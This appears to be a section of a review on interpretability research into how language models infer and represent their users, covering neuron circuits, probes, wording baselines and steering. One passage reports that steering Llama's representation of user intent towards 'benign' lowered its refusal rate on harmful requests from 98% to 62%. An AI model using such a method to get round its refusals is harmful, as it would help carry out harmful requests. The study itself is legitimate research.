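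### The neurons behind a user's gender

Arora and colleagues studied user inference in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In each prompt, a user mentions something personal and asks for the box of facts that would appear in their Wikipedia biography. One user, for example, mentions regularly going to the gym to lift heavy weights. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the entry for gender, and the model filled in "Male". They traced that word back to the neurons that contributed to it. Such boxes also have entries for occupation, religion and country of origin, but the researchers report detailed results only for gender.

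For each neuron, they calculated how often its contribution was larger in a random prompt for one gender than in a random prompt for another. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a neuron that separates the two perfectly scores 1 or 0. They listed neurons that scored at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 and whose average contribution was above 2.5% of the output score, whether for or against. The list contains 23 neurons, and these seven show the main differences:

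| Layer and neuron | What it responds to in general text | Gender it picks out | Contribution for that gender | Contribution for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no. 6791 | The word "gender" | Male | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 14, no. 11231 | Terms referring to gender | Male | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 24, no. 4684 | Specific gender markers | Male | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 27, no. 10585 | Gender markers | Male | 3.6% | 0.0% |
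| 25, no. 5082 | Indicators of gender | Female | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 18, no. 7765 | Gender identity and pronouns | Non-binary | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| 20, no. 2837 | LGBTQ+ identities and experiences | Non-binary | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The first two neurons seem to respond to the question. The researchers put the word "gender" in every prompt, and these neurons contributed almost as much when the user was not male. They would presumably contribute to a box of facts about anyone. Both scored above 0.8 at picking out male users, but this may only mean that later layers used the same signal slightly differently when the answer was "Male".

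The other five contributed at least twice as much for one gender as for the others, so they more likely depend on what the user wrote. But their descriptions are of neurons that respond to gender markers, pronouns and identities in any text, and none mentions users, as the reuse view predicts.

The descriptions are a weak guide to what a neuron does, though. An automatic system wrote them from texts that activate each neuron. In the same model, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed almost exclusively to sums ending in 7, and its description was about years such as 2017. The description missed the neuron's role in arithmetic, just as a description of a gender neuron could miss a special role in modelling users. (If the description was right about years, this neuron is itself an example of reuse.)

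The prompts also bias the case study toward finding reuse. A request for a Wikipedia biography makes the user the subject of an article, so the model can treat them as it would treat a footballer or a queen. A chatbot that adjusts its tone to a user without mentioning their gender might rely on other neurons. The case study has no control prompt about a third person, such as a user asking for a box about a brother who goes to the gym. It measured neurons' contributions to the output but did not ablate the gender neurons to see what else would fail.

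Another difficulty is that some neurons matter for everything. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these appeared in every data set and at many positions in the text. They reasoned that always-active neurons are little help in understanding any one task. But seven of the 12 are among the 23 neurons in the gender results. These seven have no description there, and they contributed less for non-binary users than for others.

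Excluding such neurons helps show what is specific to a task, but it makes the task's circuit look more separate than it is. Always-active units may also carry detailed information. When Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of their 90 always-active units in the same model with averages, accuracy on all four of their tests fell to zero, just as it did when they switched the units off. The model evidently depends on how these units' values change from token to token. Ji and colleagues count units differently, so it is unclear whether the 12 neurons are among the 90.

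### The user and other people

A stronger test of the reuse view would compare a model's representation of its user with its representations of other people. The nearest studies compare people in stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict the belief of a story's protagonist, who may be mistaken, and one to predict the belief of an "oracle" who knows the truth. The oracle's belief could be predicted from many heads, but most heads did no better than a baseline for the protagonist's. Both beliefs could be predicted from some heads, and a single probe on those heads could distinguish all four combinations of the two beliefs.

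These heads represented both people's beliefs and still kept them distinct. The same heads could also represent a user's beliefs and a character's separately, and looking only at which heads a model uses would not reveal the difference. The number of heads involved also varies between studies. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many heads represented the protagonist's belief in a model that processes both video and text.

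Heads like these may not need to hold a lasting record of each person. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) proposes that models look back at earlier information to work out who believes what. If models track their users the same way, that would fit Arora and colleagues' finding that inferences about the user had no fixed position in the text.

What models write also provides some evidence. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models rated how situations would feel, first when told to imagine being a certain person and then when told to consider such a person. The relations between emotions stayed largely the same. Some ratings changed, mainly in a few models, and distressing situations were rated as less unpleasant and less unfair when they happened to someone else. This only weakly supports the reuse view, because similar answers can come from different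 internal states, and because the "you" in these prompts was the model playing a part, not the person talking to it.

Steering gives more direct but ambiguous evidence. When Holmov and colleagues changed a model's representation of its user, the protagonist of a story it wrote changed too. This should happen if one direction represents the same trait in users and characters, but a model with a separate mechanism for users might also tailor the protagonist to its reader. Asking the steered model about a character whose traits the conversation had already stated would help distinguish these explanations. If making the user seem wealthy also made the model describe a poor character as rich, users and characters would very likely share a direction for wealth.

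None of these studies compared a user directly with someone the user describes. Researchers could do this by starting the same question about the sky with either "I'm seven" or "My niece is seven". They could train a probe for "child" on the first kind of conversation and test it on the word "niece" in the second. If the probe worked there, it would suggest the model uses the same direction for both. They would also have to check that the probe wasn't just detecting the word "seven", perhaps by using indirect clues such as a favourite cartoon.

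Even if a model uses the same direction to represent a trait in the user and in other people, it still has to track whose trait it is. Suppose a user mentions her seven-year-old niece. If the model represented only that somebody in the conversation was seven, it might give the aunt an explanation meant for a child. It could avoid this by storing each person's trait with the words that refer to them, or by adding a feature that marks a trait as the user's. Such a feature is compatible with the reuse view, because a model needs something similar for characters. In a story where Ali is seven and Wei is forty, it has to track which age belongs to whom.

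### Whether sharing is just economical

Someone who believes in a separate user mechanism could reply that it shares parts with other mechanisms because reuse is efficient. A hospital's children's ward is still a separate ward even if it uses the same laboratory and porters as the others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that most of the components shared by six tasks in one model were MLP blocks, and suggests that training may favour reusable operations because they help models generalise. Two tasks can also use different features within the same block, so a shared block doesn't necessarily mean a shared computation.

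This is a good reply to anyone who argues from overlap alone. But the children's ward also has its own beds and nurses, and a separate user mechanism would likewise need parts of its own. If the model also uses every part of that mechanism to model Ali, except for a mark meaning "this is the user", then it has a user mechanism only in the sense that it has an Ali mechanism, and hardly anyone would say it has a module for Ali.

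The comparison with Ali may be unfair, because he appears in a few stories whereas a chatbot has a user in every conversation. Chat training also rewards answers that suit that user, so it could produce specialised machinery that a model would never develop for one character. The argument from training on documents can't rule this out, because it only concerns what the model could do before chat training.

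Ji and colleagues compared models' always-active units before and after chat training. In most of the model families, the training mainly added to the units that already existed. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had 30 before and 90 after. In Gemma 3, however, the training replaced many of the original units. These units serve all kinds of tasks, so they are only weak evidence about user inference.

Researchers could look for specialised machinery by comparing the same model before and after chat training. They would give both versions the same clues about a user and about a character, then look for neurons that chat training had made important for inferences about the user but not the character. If ablating those neurons made the chat model worse at judging its users' ages but no worse at judging the character's, reading comprehension alone would no longer explain how the model infers who its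 users are.

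## Whether the answer depends on the size of the unit examined

That search would look at neurons, and a search through attention heads could give the opposite answer for the same model. Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads, while Han and colleagues found that tasks from different domains shared only 3% of their neurons. The reuse view relies mainly on studies of heads and the ablation view on studies of neurons, so they may disagree partly because their evidence comes from units of different sizes.

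### Sharing every head and almost no neurons

Two tasks could use the same attention heads but mostly different neurons. Suppose a model has four attention heads and two MLP blocks with 1,000 neurons each, and a user writes, "My teacher asked me why the sky is blue." One task is to judge whether the writer is a child, and the other is to judge whether the question is about science or history. Both tasks use the same three heads to copy information from earlier words to the end of the sentence. One head can serve both because the vector it copies can represent "probably young" in one direction and "science" in another. Each task then depends on 20 neurons across the two MLP blocks, but the tasks have only one of these neurons in common.

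If we count components, the circuits consist of the same three heads and two MLP blocks, so their overlap is 5/5 = 1. If we count neurons, the circuits share 1 of 39, an overlap of 0.03.

Ablation results depend just as much on the size of the unit. Suppose the model judges age correctly 90% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Ablating the five components in the age circuit reduces accuracy on age to 50%. Ablating the circuit for science and history does the same, because it contains the same five components. But ablating the 20 age neurons might reduce accuracy on age to 55%, while ablating the 20 neurons for science and history might reduce it only to 88%. Ablating neurons therefore gives strong evidence of an age module in the same network where ablating components gives none.

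### Six tasks measured with both units

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Michael Li and Nishant Subramani made this comparison in real models. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)";
- choosing the right name to complete a sentence, much as in Merullo and colleagues' experiment;
- answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage;
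- answering easy science questions;
- answering hard science questions.

The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters. Each contained 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Li and Subramani paired each of 1,000 examples of a task with an altered version that had a different answer. For each pair, they scored every unit by attribution patching, the technique that Han and colleagues used. The top 10% of units formed the example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples.

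They used two variants of the technique. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the altered text and the original. RelP (relevance patching) needs only one gradient, computed as though the model's nonlinear steps were linear.

They then measured three properties. A task's circuit is *consistent* if the same units matter from one example to the next. They measured this with reuse, which is the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. If nine of the ten units in an example's circuit are in the task's circuit, the share for that example is 90%.

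*Necessity* is the damage from ablating the circuit beyond the damage from ablating a random set with the same number and types of units:

necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% right, 80% without the random units and 35% without the circuit, necessity is 45/90 = 0.5.

The *specificity gap* compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks:

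gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

In the small example, the gap for judging age is 40 − 40 = 0 points with components and 35 − 2 = 33 points with neurons. The real models gave a similar contrast:

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
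| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific, and the neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

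### How much of the contrast comes from counting

Each model has only 26 to 36 MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, the average example's circuit contained at least 60% of them in every model and on every task. For addition in the two Llama models, it contained all 28. Every neuron belongs to an MLP block, so ablating that circuit disables every neuron in the model and would almost certainly impair other tasks.

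The neuron circuits were far smaller. In Gemma 2 2B they averaged 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Li and Subramani therefore changed both the size of the unit and how much of the model they removed. When they kept only the top 1% of components for each example, the circuit for addition became specific in most of the models. When they kept the top 30% of neurons, the EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

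The RelP result for components is also weaker evidence of sharing than it looks. Those circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, meaning that ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components, so they may not have captured much of any task. The gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and about zero in the other three.

These results apply more to MLP blocks, which made up most of the shared components, than to heads, most of which appeared in only one of the two circuits. But a component that appears in only one task's circuit is not necessarily specific to that task. Li and Subramani separated the components that two circuits shared from those that only one contained, this time using only components that mattered in every example. Ablating the shared set did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components that only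 one task used generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task that used them. Addition was again the exception. When the components that only addition used were ablated, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

So if researchers found a head in the circuit for judging a user's age but not in the circuit for judging Ali's, they would still have to ablate it and test the model on both tasks, because a general-purpose head could easily look like part of a user mechanism. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared three heads, and one of these put 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the name task. In a conversation, a head like this might well attend to clues about the user.

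### Why the neurons change from one example to the next

The low reuse of neurons could mean that a neuron is too small a unit, and that each step of a computation is spread over a different mixture of neurons in each example. If so, features from sparse autoencoders might be reused more consistently. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B and found that average reuse rose only from 9.4% for neurons to 17.3% for features, with most of the increase coming from addition. Component circuits in the same model had at least 91% reuse on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons, with an average specificity gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits contained only about a tenth as many units.

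Results on the name task suggest another explanation. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top-ranked features for each example greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by example.

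User inference could have the same problem, since users reveal their ages through different clues. The units that recur in at least half of the conversations might then represent only the chat format, in which case ablating them would leave user inference intact. Testing each clue separately would reduce this risk, but the circuits for different clues might then look like separate mechanisms.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

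The choice of method can matter more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP to find component circuits for the same task, the two circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both were found with EAP-IG, and about 0.38 when both were found with RelP. The problem remained at the level of neurons, where the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16. A low overlap between a circuit for users found with EAP-IG and a circuit for Ali found with RelP would therefore be no evidence of a separate user mechanism.

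The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a "neuron". Arora and colleagues compared two ways of dividing an MLP block, into its hidden units or into the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those outputs, probably because the coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary, as in the argument about rotation, while the hidden units are not.

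Circuits can also differ when the method and the task stay the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. Using five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted circuits for four levels of word frequency and for a mixture, three times each. Each circuit was a set of connections between components. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.37, only slightly below the 0.39 for repeated extractions at the same frequency with fresh examples. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore little evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

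Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested whether the differences had any function. They started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, added the connections found in only one of them, and measured how much accuracy rose on each condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the connections' own condition

Transfer efficiency is near 1 when the added connections help as much on the other conditions as on their own, and near 0 when they help only on their own condition. Across the five models, it was between 0.81 and 0.97 for copying and between 0.94 and 0.99 for a second task, subject-verb agreement. Connections that seemed specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

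High transfer would mean little if the test could not recognise separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training ten small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating most of the attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. Transfer efficiency between the two rules averaged −0.056 in those six, so the connections found for only one rule did not help with the other.

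The same test could compare users with characters. Suppose a model judges age correctly 60% of the time for both users and characters when it uses only the connections shared by both circuits, and adding the connections found only for users raises its accuracy on users to 80%. If accuracy on characters also rises, to 78%, transfer efficiency is 18/20 = 0.9, and the extra connections are not specific to users. If accuracy on characters stays at 60%, transfer efficiency is 0, and the case for a separate user mechanism is much stronger.

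But a high value would not rule out separate neurons or features. The same connection can carry different information about users and characters, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation inside components. Their control also compared one rule that depended on attention with another that depended on MLP blocks. Mechanisms for judging users and characters would probably differ much less than those rules did.

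The unit also matters when researchers check whether a circuit is sufficient. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the components in the shared core, rather than only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit of components can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that depends on unselected connections.

### What a claim of a separate user mechanism has to specify

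Anyone who claims that a model has a separate user mechanism needs to say which units they mean, but the unit alone doesn't decide the verdict. Heads can be specialised, for example. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that OLMo 1B continued repeated sequences with two highly selective heads, whereas Pythia 1B used six or more heads that also had other roles. (The evidence for OLMo is thin, because the model got only 1% of the test sequences right before the ablation and 0.05% after it.)

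Individual neurons do not always separate by domain either. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared four domains at a time in three models with a total of 939,008 MLP neurons. For each neuron, they added up its average activity in the four domains and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron equally active in all four domains would have a 25% share for each. They counted a neuron as strongly selective if one domain's share was above 60%.

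No neuron passed the threshold when the domains were groups of academic subjects, although a probe could identify the subject more than 85% of the time. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed, depending on the model. Ablating the neurons most selective for a language barely reduced performance on the other three domains. The models, unit and threshold were the same in both cases, so only the choice of domains could have changed the result.

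The answer also depends on the threshold for calling something a module. Ablating the neurons most associated with an academic subject hurt performance on that subject up to 2.4 times as much as on the others, on average, even though none of those neurons had passed the 60% test. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an absence of modules, but someone with a lower threshold could call it weak specialisation. The near-total separation of the language neurons is also partly due to the measure, because a neuron's shares add up to 1, so one with a very high share for Spanish can't also have a very high share for Chinese.

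The choice of comparison tasks can hide sharing as well as create it. The neurons most selective for code looked like a code module when compared with the three human languages. But ablating them also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than ablating random neurons did. Similarly, neurons used for inferences about the user might look separate from those used for addition and translation, but also be used for inferences about Ali.

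Armstrong and colleagues think that separate neurons develop only where the training texts for different domains use different tokens. Children and adults mostly write the same words, and people describe themselves in much the same words as they describe others. On this account, a model should have few neurons dedicated to a particular kind of user or to users in general. But Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, even though their tasks were mostly in English. The results may differ because Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by their average activity, whereas Han and colleagues chose neurons whose activity changed with the answer and influenced it.

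A testable claim would therefore have to specify the unit, the method, the threshold and the comparison tasks. For example, one could use RelP to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for judging a user's age, and those that matter for judging Ali's age. The prediction might be that ablating the first set lowers accuracy on users' ages by at least 20 points more than ablating the second. A prediction that compared user age only with addition would be much easier to meet, but meeting it wouldn't be evidence against the reuse view.

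## Whether user probes detect the user or the wording

That prediction assumes that researchers can tell when a model has classified its user as a child. Many studies use a probe for this, but even a probe that predicts "child" from the activations with 98% accuracy may be detecting the wording of the message rather than a model of the user. Children write differently from adults, so a probe could be just as accurate if the activations encoded only that a message contained "homework" and "my mum". Researchers who then traced the neurons behind the probe's output might find a mechanism that detects such words and mistake it for a user module.

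### Probes trained on role-played users

Much of this work follows the method of Chen and colleagues. They found no suitable collection of conversations with people of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. For a male user, they instructed the model to write a conversation that reflected the user's gender. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the finished text and matched the assigned label in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It usually couldn't determine education unless the user stated it.

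They trained two kinds of probe on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. For the *reading probes*, they added "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) after the user's last message and took the activations at the final token, where the model is about to name the attribute. For the *control probes*, they added nothing and took the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer.

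The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes were better for steering. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model in opposite directions, for example towards an adolescent and towards an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two kinds of user. GPT-4 succeeded more often with the control probes than with the reading probes: on 100% against 90% of the questions for age, 93% against 80% for gender, 100% against 87% for education and 97% against 93% for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes work better because they come from activations in which the model is preparing to do what the user asked, rather than to describe the user.

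Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 19 had degrees, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. Someone who guessed "adult", "college" and "female" for everybody would have been right more than 80% of the time. The dashboard's mistakes are more interesting, because several times a probe that was wrong about the person still matched how the chatbot treated them. For example, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard listed him as a woman.

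Their main argument that the probes don't just detect wording is that accuracy generally rose from the earlier layers to the later ones. If the probes detected only wording, they should have been about as accurate on the first layers.

### How much the words give away

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this more directly by training a classifier on the same conversations without a language model. The classifier received only counts of words, pairs of neighbouring words, and strings of two to four characters, with common ones given less weight.

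Garg's general proposal is to read every probe score against two reference points. Let *T* be the property that the probe predicts, *O* a simple description of the input, such as its word counts, and *I* the whole input. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Var(*T*) measures how much the property varies, and E[Var(*T* | *O*)] is the average variation that remains once *O* is known. If word counts remove 90% of the variation in users' ages, the floor is 0.9. The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

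*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as "child" and "adult", Garg uses accuracy instead. The floor here is a *wording floor*, the accuracy achievable from the words of the text alone, without a language model. The headroom is the gap between this floor and the ceiling of 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time recovers 80% of the headroom if the floor is 0.5, and none of it if the floor is 0.9.

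| Attribute | Most common answer | Word counts, whole conversation | Word counts, user's messages only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes did about as well as word counts, and the control probes did slightly worse. Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of its floor, even though Chen and colleagues reported the score from the best layer for each attribute, which favours the probes. The headroom is so small that *U* means little. For gender, the probe's lead of 0.02 over the floor is about a quarter of the headroom, but a few different test conversations could erase that lead.

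Some of the clues may come from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data had no LLaMa2Chat conversations for education.) Garg attributes part of the drop in accuracy to style. That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status, because a classifier both trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations did better, reaching 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, such a classifier reached only 0.77, so LLaMa2Chat's conversations probably contain fewer clues about gender. Garg had no scores for the probes when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, and they might have been more accurate than the word classifier.

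The accuracy achievable from wording alone also weakens the argument based on probe accuracy rising with depth. The probes read a single token at the end of the conversation, and in the early layers the attention heads have had little chance to bring clues there from previous messages. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the heads were only collecting telltale words.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat had instructions to make the attribute show, and word counts already reach 0.98 accuracy, so even a perfect user model could barely do better. Garg therefore concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model in LLaMa2Chat.

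A probe can score below its floor even when the model represents the thing in question. Garg also examined Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when the opponent traps them. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty was right for only 74% of squares. The floor was 80%, the score of a classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored the changes of colour. A linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right 99% of the time, compared with a floor of 81%. The network represented each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. A probe for "under 13" could fail in the same way if a chatbot represented its users by how much they seem to know.

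### Clues that the probe has not met before

Training a probe on one kind of clue and testing it on another can lower the accuracy it reaches from wording alone. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) came close to doing this in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They objected that Chen and colleagues' conversations conveyed the user's attributes mostly through stereotypes, so the effect of a stereotype couldn't be separated from the effect of knowing who the user is.

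Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each began with an introduction that either stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or revealed nothing. In the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and gave them a "no information" option, then applied them to the later rounds.

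Stereotypes changed the probes' readings even when users had stated nothing about themselves. In Gemma 2 9B, the race probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, such as miso soup, and in 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The introductions used to train the probes didn't mention soup, so a word classifier trained on them would not have learned to connect miso soup with being Asian, and that connection must have come from the language model.

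But the model may have done so in its replies, which were part of the conversations. After a user mentions miso soup, a model may well recommend other Asian dishes. The word "Asian" would then be in the text, and a classifier trained on introductions such as "I am Asian" could detect it. To rule this out, someone would have to compute the wording floor for these conversations or remove the replies.

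The probe readings for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards "child" as neutral conversations went on, although the user had said nothing about age. A probe trained on one-line introductions may be unreliable several rounds into a conversation.

In the most revealing conversations, a user states one identity and then mentions interests stereotypically associated with another. A user model should mostly keep the stated identity, but in Gemma the probe often predicted the stereotyped group. For users who said they were white, for example, it did so more than half of the time. Either the model had revised its estimate of the user's identity, or the probe was detecting the topic of the text.

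The models' answers help show whether a probe detects the user or the wording. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked each model indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user. When the stereotypes conflicted with the user's stated gender, Gemma's answers mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. The gender probe was therefore probably detecting something that affected how Gemma treated the user. The answers showed no such consistent rise for race, so Gemma's race probe may have been at least partly detecting the cultural associations of the food and hobbies.

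Holmov and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether probes trained on stated cues also work on ordinary conversation. They put a sentence about the user in front of an unrelated task, such as "I don't have much money. Explain why filing an income tax return is mandatory", and trained one set of probes on 15,000 such prompts. They trained another set on natural conversations, using the model's own answers to questions about the user as labels. They tested both sets on both kinds of text. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give rare answers the same weight as common ones. Guessing would score about 0.34.

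| Probes trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | Stated cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Stated cues | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| The model's own beliefs | Stated cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The model's own beliefs | Natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on stated cues were almost perfect on similar prompts and close to chance on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a user who states an attribute differently from a user whose attribute must be inferred. If so, a module found with prompts like "I'm seven" might have little to do with how a chatbot normally recognises children.

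At least part of the drop has a simpler explanation. Each value of an attribute had only four phrasings, and the same four appeared in training and testing, with only the tasks changed. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising a few fixed sentences. Such a probe could fail on natural conversations even if the model represents both kinds of user in the same way.

The labels for the natural conversations are also a problem, because the model has to pick an option when asked, even if the conversation reveals nothing about the attribute. A person who asks for help with a spreadsheet, for example, may reveal nothing about their income or continent. Holmov and colleagues found that the model's default user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. A probe trained on explicit statements cannot learn these defaults, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.43 includes both failures to recognise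 an inferred attribute and failures to predict what the model says when it has little evidence.

The third row of the table is better evidence for a user model. The probes trained on the model's beliefs scored well above guessing on Holmov and colleagues' sentences, even though few people introduce themselves that way in real conversations. But a word classifier could also learn from 50,000 natural conversations that talk of not having money goes with a low income, and Holmov and colleagues didn't train one. If a classifier trained on the same beliefs scored only 0.40 on the stated cues, a probe score of 0.72 would be strong evidence that the activations contain more than the wording.

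### What steering adds

Steering doesn't have the same problem, because the text stays the same. If adding a vector for "adolescent" changes a model's advice about formal hairstyles, the words of the question can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' directions can therefore change the model's answers, which a word classifier can't do, however accurate it is.

Their results also show that a direction's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it steers the model. The control probes predicted every attribute less accurately than word counts did, but they steered the model better than the reading probes. Discarding every probe that was no more accurate than word counts would therefore have removed the set that steered better.

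The best-controlled result comes from Holmov and colleagues, who shifted Llama's activations along the direction for the user's intent, from adversarial to benign. Llama then refused 62% of harmful requests, down from 98%. It refused 87% when they used random vectors of the same size, and also when they changed its representation of the user's gender. Disturbing the activations therefore explains 11 points of the fall, and the other 25 depend on the direction. But that direction may also partly represent how harmful the request is.

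The main question steering leaves open is whether a direction represents the user or just a topic. The "adolescent" direction might stand for anything to do with teenagers, just as the neurons for France might represent France in general. If so, adding it would make the model mention school dances when asked about hair, and GPT-4 would correctly match the answer to an adolescent. Chen and colleagues' test can't distinguish this from a change in the user model, because it measures only whether the answer suits the group. Guessing would match half of the pairs correctly, and they report no comparison with random vectors.

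Neplenbroek and colleagues found some signs that user probes detect the wording. Steering towards the identity that a user had stated was highly effective at countering stereotypes, but as they increased the steering strength, the answers mentioned the group more and more, until they consisted of nothing but its name. A direction that makes a group's name more likely would produce this result. On the other hand, one of Chen and colleagues' participants asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and received an itinerary for eight days. An assumption about the user's budget would explain the shorter holiday well, but it is harder to see why a direction for words about poverty would cause it. This is only an anecdote, but tests like it could be much more informative than asking whether an answer sounds like a teenager's.

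Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried something similar by steering towards "no information" when the user had stated nothing. The model then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in its answers to indirect questions.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had more success by removing a direction. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, and one without. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Cues to a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues to a white user changed them in none. For each pair, they subtracted the neutral conversation's activations from those of the conversation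 with cues. Larger differences went with larger changes in the recommendations. For cues to a Black user, the size of the difference correlated with the share of stereotypical films at between 0.72 and 0.85.

In three of the models, they then averaged these differences and removed the resulting direction while the model wrote its answer. This could suppress the effect of the cues. It worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics and left scores on general tests largely intact. Their success at removing one attribute's influence without affecting another's varied between models and attributes.

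This is good evidence that the models themselves use the direction. Matching the topics also removes some of the difference in wording, but the models could still be responding to the cue words themselves. A model might recommend films about Black families after any mention of Kwanzaa, even if the user had said that a neighbour was celebrating it, because the films and the festival are related. The correlation has the same weakness, because a more distinctive cue could change both the activations and the recommendations without any inference about the user.

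### Conversations that would separate the user from the wording

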